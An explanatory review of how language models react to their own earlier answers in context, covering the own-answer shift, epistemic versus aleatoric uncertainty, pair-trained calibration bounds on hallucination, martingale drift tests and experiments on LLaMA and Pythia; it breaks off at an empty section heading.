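# What language models' reactions to their own earlier answers reveal about their knowledge

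## How a model's earlier answer enters its context, and what it means for a model to know

In self-conditioning, a language model produces new text while its own earlier text is still in its context. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their context is everything they take as input when they write a reply, so their earlier replies affect later ones. If someone asks a model to name the largest lake in Sweden, leaves the reply in the conversation and asks again, the probabilities of the possible replies are different the second time. Some researchers read that change as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, others as a tendency to stick to the answer already given, and others as the ordinary effect that any text has on such a model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly,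 for cases where a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely.

### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a language model as this probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which picks one token from the distribution, usually using a random number. The program adds that token to the sequence, computes a new distribution and picks again until the answer ends.

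Because of sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Vänern" and 0.3 to "Vättern", about six in ten replies will name Vänern. A setting called temperature controls how closely sampling follows these probabilities. At temperature 1, it follows them exactly. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

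The usual notation is p(y | x), the probability of answer y given context x. In a chat, x includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest question. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat software turns the whole conversation into a single token sequence, with markers for who is speaking, and the model continues that sequence as it would any other text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data.

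A model's earlier answer carries over to the next turn only as text, next to a marker that assigns it to the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer by default sends the full conversation history with every request, and OpenAI likewise describes each request as independent and stateless. Both companies also offer services that store the conversation and feed it back in. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and whether that reasoning stays in the context varies. Anthropic keeps it by default for its newer models and strips it for older ones, so an older model's context contains its earlier conclusion but not the reasoning that led to it.

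### What counts as knowing

"The largest lake in Sweden is" has one correct continuation, while "My favourite lake is" has hundreds of reasonable ones. A model might give its top candidate a probability of 0.4 in both cases, and we could not tell from that number alone that the model is missing a fact only in the first case.

Uncertainty about the Swedish lake is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more information would remove it. Uncertainty about the favourite is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even with full knowledge, because several answers are valid or the outcome is random. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra data can improve on a forecast of 50% heads. A small change in wording can turn one kind into the other. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with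 Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "Vänern is the largest lake in", where the next word is nearly fixed, with "Vänern is", where many words could follow.

Often both kinds of uncertainty are present at once. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to say something about digit 5641 of pi. A model may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it does not know the digit, or because there are many other ways to reply, such as saying that the digit is odd.

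A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) treats calibration as a starting point for honesty in AI systems. But a calibrated model can still be ignorant. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model predicts heads with 50% probability, either because it knows that the coin is fair or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Over many flips, its forecasts are equally well calibrated in both cases. To separate them, the model would also have to report accurately how far its 50% may lie from the particular coin's true probability of heads, which Johnson and colleagues call second-order calibration.

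*Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces the common test of whether a model knows a fact to Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a fact as known if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model can pass this test with one wording and fail with another that means the same. It may also correctly complete a sentence about Lionel Messi's club, Inter Miami, and miss the related fact that he lives in Miami. Johnson and colleagues use a more demanding standard, which compares the model's whole distribution over answers with the true one. For the largest lake in Sweden, the model must put nearly all the probability on Vänern, so a model that puts 0.97 on Vättern does not know the answer, however confident it is. For people's favourite lakes, the model's probabilities must match how often people give each answer. A model can "know" this distribution perfectly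 and still be unable to guess the next person's answer.

### The own-answer shift

The simplest measure of how a model reacts to its earlier answer is the own-answer shift, p(y | x, y shown) − p(y | x). This is the probability assigned to answer y, given question x, when the context presents y as the model's earlier answer, minus the probability when y is not in the context.

In an invented example, a model gives "Vänern" a probability of 0.55 without any earlier answer in context, and 0.80 when the transcript contains "Vänern" as its earlier reply. The own-answer shift is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. A second invented model is already nearly certain, and its probability rises from 0.97 to 0.99. Its shift is only 0.02, so the earlier answer appears to have little effect on it.

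A small shift may not be a sign of knowledge. A probability of 0.97 can rise by only 0.03, whatever is happening inside the model. Some researchers therefore work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which has no ceiling. On this scale, the unsure model rises by 1.19, from 0.20 to 1.39, and the nearly certain one by 1.12, from 3.48 to 4.60. The shifts differ more than tenfold in probability but hardly at all in log-odds. Anyone who treats small shifts as evidence of knowledge has to say which scale they mean, or else put a wrong answer in the context, because a wrong answer that starts near zero has plenty of room to rise.

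### Four ways to show a model its answer

Researchers have put answers back into the context in quite different forms, and the form affects what a shift can mean.

The simplest layout places a copy of the question and a candidate answer before the question itself. Ahdritz and colleagues take the tokens a model rates most likely to come next and build one new prompt for each. For example, a prompt might be "The largest lake in Sweden is Vättern", then a token that marks the start of a new document, then "The largest lake in Sweden is". They look at how readily the model repeats the candidate. Nothing in the prompt attributes the copied line to the model, and the document marker makes it look like a separate source. Johnson and colleagues use a similar layout with models they train to predict pairs of independent answers, with the first answer in context when the model predicts the second.

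In a chat, the earlier answer can appear more naturally, in the model's own previous turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ask a model to choose between two options for a city's latitude. The follow-up prompt contains the model's turn, either with its answer ("My answer is b") or with the letter replaced by "xx", and asks for a final answer. It also has a slot for advice from another model, which the researchers can blank out too. Since both versions ask for a final answer, comparing them separates the effect of seeing the earlier answer from the effect of being asked again. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, puts a Yes or No in the previous turn and then asks a different question about the same thing, for example whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding.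 Armstrong measures the log-odds of Yes on the second question after a first Yes, minus the log-odds after a first No. This measure is related to the own-answer shift but differs from it because the answer in context and the answer under study belong to different questions.

*B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) puts the same question to a model 30 times in one conversation and compares how often each answer appears with its frequency in 30 separate conversations. The score is the frequency in the separate conversations minus the frequency in the single one, so a positive score means that an answer becomes rarer when the model can see its earlier answers. Its sign is therefore the reverse of the own-answer shift. Repetition also changes the task somewhat, since someone who asks for a random digit 30 times presumably wants some variety, whereas the correct answer to which digit is the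 only even prime remains 2 however often the question is asked.

In the remaining method, Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a "Proposed Answer", ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability the model gives to "true", which they call P(True). Unlike the own-answer shift, this method requires the model only to judge the answer, not to produce it again. A model may recognise a correct answer that it would seldom write unprompted. The subtitle of *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this sort of thing "hidden factual knowledge".

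### Sampled and planted answers

An answer in the model's turn can be sampled, meaning that the model drew it from its own probabilities, or planted, meaning that it came from another source, such as the experimenter. Planting an answer is easy because the developer supplies the transcript. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". Its newer models reject a prefill, which is text the developer writes as the start of the current reply, but developers can still write the earlier turns.

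Real conversations contain sampled answers, but a model mostly samples answers to which it assigns high probability, so a study that uses only sampled answers includes few that the model considered very unlikely. With planted answers, the experimenter chooses what the earlier answer says. Armstrong can run the same conversation with Yes and with No, check that the two versions differ in exactly one token, and trace any later difference to that token. Sinha and colleagues write whole histories of earlier outputs with whatever error rate they want.

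A drawback of planted answers is that they may be text the model would rarely write. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from a third party's. They could still have an implicit way, since a model assigns some tokens far lower probabilities than others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) investigates whether chat-trained models react differently to their own text and to text that someone else has attributed to them. If they do, a result obtained with planted answers may not hold for answers sampled from the model.

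### Three views of the shift

On the ignorance view, a model moves toward an answer in its context because the answer supplies information the model lacks. The shift should therefore be large for a fact the model doesn't know and close to zero for one it knows, even if the answer in the context is wrong. Johnson and colleagues summarize the idea as "an expert doesn't need to cheat". But an answer the model sampled from its own probabilities adds no information about the question, and a model that recognised the answer as its own guess would have no reason to move. A shift is therefore evidence of ignorance only if the model treats the guess as if it came from someone who might know better.

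On the loyalty view, the model shifts toward its earlier answer because the transcript presents that answer as its own. Kumaran and colleagues write of "a drive to maintain consistency with prior commitments", and Armstrong calls the tendency self-commitment. Armstrong distinguishes it from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, because nobody in the conversation has asked for agreement. If this view is right, the earlier answer should influence the model whether or not it knows the fact in question, most visibly when the experimenter has planted a wrong answer to an easy question. The same words should have less influence when they are presented as someone else's.

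On the ordinary-context view, a model is more likely to repeat any answer in its context, whoever wrote it, because developers train models to predict the next token from the text so far. Sinha and colleagues offer this as the likely reason why errors lead to more errors. The shift toward the earlier answer should be small when the model knows the fact, since one line of text has little influence compared with everything the model learned in training, and large when it doesn't. The ignorance view predicts something close to this. Unlike the loyalty view, the ordinary-context view predicts that, for a factual question, a claim from the user or a document should cause about as large a shift as the same claim in the model's own earlier answer.

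Repetition is harder to interpret when the question asks for a favourite lake. Someone who has just named Lake Tahoe will very probably name it again, and a model that has learned how people write will predict that, even without a gap in its knowledge or any attachment to its earlier answer. If a document boundary separates the two sentences, the second could come from a stranger, and most of the reason to repeat Tahoe disappears.

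## The view that a shift shows ignorance: the mathematical case

Johnson and colleagues prove the ignorance view for one kind of model, which they train on pairs of true answers to the same question. If such a model is well calibrated, its shift toward a repeated answer measures how far its probabilities lie from the true ones. Ordinary chat models are not trained this way, so it matters which parts of the proof depend on that training.

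### Why one answer per question is not enough

Suppose a model looks at X-ray scans, predicts whether the bone needs a cast, and gives 50% for a large group of them. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the same prediction can have two explanations. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over it, or half the scans may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. If the data contain only one doctor's verdict per scan, half the verdicts are "yes" in both situations, so collecting more scans doesn't help tell them apart.

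A second doctor's independent verdict on each scan does help, because two doctors always agree on a clear scan but agree on an ambiguous one only half the time.

Many existing methods do not use the second verdict. With an ensemble, for example, developers train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. This method can fail. When Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble on a large dataset with a pattern too fine for its networks to fit, the networks converged on similar wrong predictions. They hardly disagreed, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low where its predictions were wrong.

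### Learning when to copy

In pair training, each example consists of a question x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, drawn independently from the same source, for example by asking two randomly chosen annotators. The model predicts y₁ from x, then y₂ from x and y₁. The training objective is the standard one, which rewards high probability on the answers that occur, so no one has to label what the model knows.

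Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. If the model is unsure which lake is the largest in Sweden, copying the first answer improves its accuracy, because that answer almost completely predicts the second. Copying would make the model less accurate when the question is about favourite lakes and it has already learned how popular each lake is, because one stranger's choice doesn't help predict the next stranger's. Training therefore teaches the model to copy only as far as its own ignorance makes copying useful.

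After training, the test doesn't require a second true answer. The model proposes an answer y, and the tester inserts y as the first answer and measures the probability of y as the second, p(y | y, x). The own-answer shift is this probability minus p(y | x).

### Second-order calibration

A model can't distinguish between all questions, so in effect it groups them and treats those in a group alike. Ordinary calibration requires its probability for an answer to equal the average true probability across the group. Second-order calibration also requires it to estimate correctly how much the true probabilities vary within the group. Johnson and colleagues define this variation as a covariance matrix, with a variance for each answer and a covariance for each pair of answers.

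*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with pictures that show a vase or two faces. One set contains only the classic ambiguous drawing, which people see either way half the time. The true probability of "vase" is 0.5 for every picture, so its variance is 0. The other set mixes clear vases with clear faces that the classifier has not learned to tell apart. The true probability is 1 for half of these pictures and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 1/4. A calibrated classifier assigns "vase" a probability of 50% in both sets, so the variance is needed to distinguish them.

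This variance can be calculated from pairs of answers. Let q be the true probability of answer y on a particular question. The model has no access to q, which may differ from one question to the next within a group. Two independent people both answer y with probability q². Across the group, the share of first answers equal to y is the average of q, and the share of pairs in which both answers are y is the average of q². A model calibrated on pairs gets both averages right, and the variance of q is the average of q² minus the square of the average of q.

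In the model's own terms, the average of q is p(y | x) and the average of q² is p(y | x) × p(y | y, x). The variance is therefore

V = p(y | x) × (p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)),

which is the model's initial probability multiplied by the own-answer shift. Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. Learning to copy at the right times and learning to report one's own ignorance accurately are the same task.

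V equals the expected squared distance between the model's probability and the true one. It also gives a margin of error, since for any fraction β, the true probability differs from the model's by √(V/β) or more in at most β of cases. For example, if a model gives each coin in a set a 50% chance of heads and V = 0.0005, then taking β = 0.05 shows that at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

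### A bound on wrong answers

For free-form text, V is hard to use. A given sentence may have a probability of 0.002 simply because there are many ways to say the same thing, and V is then tiny whether or not the model knows the fact. The ratio

C = p(y | x) / p(y | y, x)

avoids this, because the difficulty of guessing the exact wording affects both probabilities and largely cancels. For a calibrated model, C lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only when the model's probability for y is exactly right.

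C also limits how often the model can hallucinate. Johnson and colleagues call y a "statistical hallucination" if the true source would never give it, so that q = 0. Suppose q is above zero on a share s of the questions in a group. The square of q's average divided by the average of q² equals s if q has the same value on all of those questions, and is smaller if q varies among them. This ratio is C, so s is at least C, and y is a statistical hallucination on at most a share 1 − C of the questions.

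A calibrated model that answers only when C is above 0.95 will therefore give wrong answers less than 5% of the time. This holds for any method of choosing answers that uses only the model's own probabilities. The limit applies to many questions taken together, not to each one. What counts as a hallucination also depends on the people who supplied the pairs. If some of them believe that Vättern is the largest lake in Sweden, "Vättern" does not count as one.

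Two invented cases with four candidate answers illustrate V and C. In one, exactly one candidate is true and the model has no idea which, so it gives each a probability of 0.25. Once it sees an answer from someone who knows, it repeats that answer with probability 1. Then V = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and C = 0.25. The bound allows up to 75% wrong answers, which is how often a random guess among the four is wrong.

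In the other case all four answers are equally valid, people choose each equally often, and the model knows this. It again gives each answer a probability of 0.25, but one person's choice doesn't help to predict the next, so the probability stays at 0.25. Now V = 0 and C = 1.

### Tests on images and digits of pi

Johnson and colleagues tested V on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each sorted into one of ten categories by more than 50 people. That many labels per image gives a rough estimate of the true probabilities. The models predicted what fraction of people would choose each category. The main measure was second-order calibration error, the gap between a model's reported variance and its actual squared error.

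The two pair-trained networks had errors of 0.018 and 0.009, against 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks. The better one used a design called SNGP, which lowers a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The same design without pair training had an error of 0.048, so most of the improvement came from pair training. Both versions classified 94.9% of images correctly, so pair training did not reduce accuracy.

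A harder version of the task added categories and scrambled the middle of each image. The ensemble's actual squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained SNGP network's estimate was 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150. The networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

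To test C on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were randomly chosen true statements about the digit, such as whether it is even or how many letters its name has. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. The table shows statements about the 2506th digit, which the model had not learned, and the 236th, which it had learned was eight. The probabilities are converted from the logarithms they report.

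| Digit | Model's statement | Probability before | Probability after seeing it | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2506th | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.094 |
| 2506th | "Sure, that's six" | 0.82% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| 2506th | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.51% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 2506th | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 236th | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 236th | "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters" | 0.013% | under 0.000001% | 15,000 |

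All these probabilities are low, even for the correct "That's eight", so they would be a poor guide to what the model knows. C is a much better one. A model with no information about the digit should have a C of about 0.5 for "even", 0.3 for "5 letters" (three, seven and eight) and 0.1 for any particular digit. The scores are close to these values except for "six", which the model may have treated as more likely than other digits.

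The last row should be impossible in a calibrated model, where C cannot exceed 1. "Eight" has five letters, but the model had sampled an unlikely wrong answer. When the tester presented that mistake as an expert's answer, the model became far less likely to repeat it, so the own-answer shift was negative. Similar outliers, some of 10,000 or more, tended to occur when the sampled sentence was malformed and unlike anything in training. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose C is far from 1 in either direction. Scores slightly above 1 usually belonged to correct answers.

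Across 120 statements sampled for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually at or slightly below the bound of 1 − C. The bound therefore held fairly well for a model that was only approximately calibrated, though this was a toy task with only true statements in the training data.

### Forecasts that do not drift

Related mathematics deals with longer runs of a model's own samples. A Bayesian predictor starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. If it has no information about a coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it forecasts heads with probability 1/2. Suppose it then samples a toss from its own forecast and treats the result as a real observation. Its forecast for heads rises to 2/3 after heads and falls to 1/3 after tails. Each result happens half the time, so the average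 forecast is still 1/2.

A Bayesian predictor's forecast stays the same on average however many of its own samples it updates on, though any single sample may change it. This is called the martingale property. It holds because a forecast that is expected to rise is already too low.

In the coin example, V for heads is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of a bias that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So a perfect Bayesian predictor that treats its own samples as data has a positive own-answer shift, and the size of the shift reflects how little it knows about the coin. This is consistent with the absence of drift, because the own-answer shift covers only the runs in which the sample was heads, while drift averages over all runs.

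Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, show why this matters in practice with the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest, one after another. The generated results contain no information beyond the 50 real ones and what the model had already learned. If adding them changes the forecast on average, the model has produced apparent knowledge from nothing, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

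Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. Each prompt contained a list of random data from a known source: zeros and ones resembling coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, or short text records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The model then continued the list many times. They checked whether the average of the samples stayed the same from the first continuation to later ones, as it should, and whether a sample helped predict if later samples would drift up or down, which it should not. They compared the results with the range in which a true Bayesian predictor's results would fall 95% of the time.

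Most models stayed within the range on zeros and ones when the continuation was half as long as the original list, GPT-4 being the main exception. Violations were more common when the continuation was twice as long as the list. On the bell-curve data shown in the main results, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on the patient records, and both deviated. The large GPT-3 did better on zeros and ones than its two successors, and Falck and colleagues suggest this may be because the successors were trained to follow instructions.

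They also measured how much the continuations differed from one another, a sign of how unsure the model is about the source. This spread should shrink at a known rate as the list of real data grows. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the lists were short.

### How serious are the violations?

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from context in these models is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that the models are not exactly Bayesian but argue that the departures do little harm to their predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes lists of 256 random symbols and measured how much worse the models predicted the next symbol than an ideal Bayesian would. The difference was 0.011 to 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.022 to 0.039 bits with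 four (a fair coin toss contains 1 bit). These lists came from outside the model, however. When a model reads its own answers, each forecast supplies the data for the next, so an error that is negligible in one forecast can still accumulate.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary use in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with all its earlier answers in context. On a commonsense test, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the sequence began with five answers that the model had given in separate requests.

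But forecasts can be stable without being accurate or well calibrated. The model got 78% of the commonsense questions right when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues instead took the average over a long sequence as its answer, it got 50% right without the five starting answers and 78% with them. The starting answers made the model less well calibrated on this test than direct questioning did, although they improved calibration on another.

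Models' beliefs drift in a different way during reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used another model to rate how strongly six language models believed a claim at successive points in their written reasoning. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict the direction in which it will change. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, it did to some degree, as beliefs that started high tended to rise more, or fall less, than those that started low. On forecasting questions, combinations in which this tendency was stronger also had less accurate forecasts. Random error in the ratings is unlikely to explain the pattern, because a starting belief rated too high by chance would tend to be rated lower the next time.

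Models can come much closer to the ideal if their training data have the right structure. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained small models on sequences of coin tosses, each from a single coin of unknown bias, which extends pair training to many answers. They showed one model 5 ones and 27 zeros, let it continue the sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The spread of these shares closely matched the exact Bayesian uncertainty about the coin. Even such models are not perfect. *Position* (2025), a paper on networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction, reports that their forecasts narrow slightly over the first few samples before stabilising.

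### What carries over to chat models

The proof for V and C requires a model that is calibrated on pairs of independent true answers, and chat models aren't systematically trained on such pairs. When an answer appears twice in a web page or a conversation, the second is often a quotation, a summary or the same person repeating themselves. A model trained on such text learns to repeat answers for reasons unrelated to its ignorance.

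Suppose a chat model knows that four lakes are equally popular, but moves its probabilities halfway toward the answer it has just given. After it answers "Tahoe", its probability for Tahoe rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The formulas then give V = 0.094 and C = 0.4, which would suggest considerable ignorance even though the model knows the distribution perfectly.

The martingale test would not detect this habit either. The probability of Tahoe rises to 0.625 in the quarter of cases where the model names Tahoe and falls to 0.125 in the rest, so the average stays at 0.25 × 0.625 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.25. A model that passes the test may therefore be an uncertain Bayesian or a habitual copier, although one that fails is not a consistent Bayesian.

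The formula can also err in the opposite direction. If a model gives the wrong answer "Vättern" a probability of 0.97 before seeing it and 0.99 after, C is 0.98, which would suggest that at most 2% of such answers are wrong. That would be true on average for a calibrated model, but a chat model that is confidently wrong about a whole class of facts would pass the check every time.

Developers could collect pairs for chat models, and Johnson and colleagues suggest doing so during fine-tuning, the training that adapts a finished model. They also show that for yes-or-no questions, a separate set of paired answers is enough to correct a badly calibrated model's margins of error without retraining the model. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the outputs of models that already report a variance, then make a similar correction. With n paired examples, the remaining error shrinks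 roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Some questions will never have pairs, such as those about a patient's health outcome, which Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues note happens only once.

Even with pair training, a model could still treat its own guess as evidence, which it is not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is, so the box the expert opens always contains it. When the model plays without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still 1/2. The paper calls this a self-delusion. Its remedy is to treat the model's choices as interventions, so that the model infers nothing about the prize's location from its own choice,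 only from what comes out of the box.

Johnson and colleagues use the same delusion deliberately. They present the model's guess as if an expert had given it, and use the resulting jump in probability only as a measurement. In one experiment, a model learned to cross a frozen lake from experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, every route over the ice had a low C, because an expert's choosing it would have shown that it was safe. A rule that rejected any route whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05 left only the paths around the lake.

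This works because the model's predictions shift as if an expert had written its guess. A chat model that made full use of the marker that labels its own turn would treat the guess as an intervention, and its predictions would not shift, however ignorant it was.

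## The view that a shift shows ignorance: tests on language models

Ordinary language models don't train on pairs of independent answers, but they may still learn to copy selectively. Separate web pages nearly always agree on the largest lake in Sweden, but often differ on favourite lakes. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of openly available models from 2023.

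### The in-context learning test

The test gives the model one prompt for each likely completion. Each prompt states the full sentence and then repeats it without the completion, as in "The largest lake in Sweden is Vättern" followed by "The largest lake in Sweden is", with a document-start token before each copy. Ahdritz and colleagues compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities for each prompt and take the lowest entropy as the score. They treat a low score as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

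Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 2 if four tokens have 0.25 each.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four lake names, all single tokens. If a first copy that ends in "Vättern" raises Vättern to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24. If the text is "My favourite lake is" and the first copy raises the named lake only to 0.4, with 0.2 for each of the others, the entropy is still 1.92 bits.

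The score is a looser measure than the own-answer shift. It doesn't depend on whether the token the model has become sure of is the one in the hint, and because it takes the minimum, a strong reaction to a single candidate is enough to determine it.

Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a network of this type can learn to copy selectively. They trained a small language model, with about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on questions written in zeros and ones. The first bit gave the question's type, the next bits identified the question, and a final bit gave the answer. Each question of one type had a fixed answer, chosen at random, which the model could in principle memorise. For the other type, the researchers drew a new answer every time. Some training prompts included the target question with an answer, which the model could copy.

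In the examples they show, the trained model began with roughly equal probabilities for 0 and 1. When the prompt supplied an answer to a question of the fixed type, the model moved to that answer, whether or not it was right. When the question was of the random type, the model's probabilities did not change. The ignorance view predicts this behaviour, but the model could identify the type of question from the opening bit, and ordinary sentences carry no such label.

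### A larger model as the answer key

To score the test on real text, the researchers needed to know which uncertainties were epistemic. Nobody has the true probabilities for free-form text, so they used a larger model from the same family as a substitute. If LLaMA 7B (7 billion parameters) was uncertain about a token and LLaMA 65B was nearly certain, the smaller model probably lacked knowledge that could be learned, so the researchers labelled its uncertainty epistemic. If both models were uncertain, the researchers labelled the uncertainty aleatoric.

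The LLaMA texts were Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't simply recite them. The researchers kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits. They divided these into two groups, tokens on which the larger model's entropy was close to zero and tokens on which it was in the same range as the small model's, and dropped those in between. They also balanced the groups by size and by the preceding token, since any model is uncertain after a full stop.

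These labels are rough, because the larger model has gaps in its knowledge too. One of the test's apparent failures is a biography that breaks off in the middle of what looks like the date of death. LLaMA 30B was uncertain how the text continued, so the label was aleatoric, and the test was marked wrong because it classified the uncertainty as epistemic. But a date of death is a fact, so the test's classification was arguably correct.

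Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to write questions whose type was clear from the start. For example, a question about who wrote a certain book has one answer, while a request for a book by a certain author often has many. They dropped this approach before publication because the prompts were too uniform and the models often didn't respond as expected.

### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (a token with the epistemic label) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

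| Small model | Larger model | Small model's entropy | AUC of plain entropy | AUC of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B | 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Given one token of each kind, the test picks out the epistemic one about 60 to 70% of the time. The comparison with plain entropy somewhat overstates the test's advantage, because the narrow ranges limit how well plain entropy can distinguish the two kinds. Still, LLaMA's tendency to copy carries some information about what it is missing, even though nobody trained it for that.

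Most of this information disappears without the document separator. In one comparison, the standard test reached an AUC of 0.68, but removing the separator cut it to 0.56, no better than plain entropy. Using an end-of-document token instead of the start token gave 0.62. This is probably because a sentence repeated within one document tends to end the same way, whatever it is about. The separator makes the first copy look like it came from another source, as in pair prediction. A chat transcript marks where each turn begins, but it is still one document, so a model's shift toward its earlier answer in a chat may be much weaker evidence of what it knows.

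Other changes to the prompt mattered less. With irrelevant text between the two copies, the AUC was 0.64. When the researchers used random tokens as hints instead of the model's own candidates, it was still 0.61. A random token usually makes a nonsensical ending that no informed source would write, so part of the signal seems to come from how easily the model copies anything in that position, rather than from weighing the hint as evidence.

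The test failed on Pythia, with an AUC of about 0.54 on Wikipedia. Plain entropy did as well or better. The Pythia models tended to repeat the hint word for word whatever the text was about. Ahdritz and colleagues again suspect the separator, because LLaMA has separate tokens for the start and end of a document and Pythia has only one for the end, but they did not confirm the cause.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to predict the label, did much better. Their AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 for LLaMA 7B. Putting back the tokens on which the larger model was neither sure nor very unsure lowered it to 0.80 to 0.85. Probes trained only on Wikipedia still reached about 0.8 on computer code. For Pythia 1.4B, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.90, so its activations contained information about which tokens a better model would be sure of, even though its copying did not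 reflect this. A model that copies everything may still represent the difference between facts and free choices.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measured how much a statement in the context changes Pythia models' answers to questions such as what the official language of a place is, for real and invented names. The larger models changed their answers less for familiar names than for unfamiliar ones. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about either. This supports the ignorance view with a simpler prompt, and with names whose familiarity doesn't depend on another model's assessment.

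Since 2024, researchers have mostly tried other ways to separate the two uncertainties. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) still compares the model with a better one, but uses an ideal model for this, and estimates the distance to it from a few internal features, including how far the model relies on its context. The method needs a small number of labelled examples. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes other methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and check how much the answers vary. It also reports that common measures of total uncertainty get much worse when questions are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about a question's ambiguity helped to predict errors with every model and dataset it tested, but its method needs training questions that people have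 labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Suggestibility in chat models

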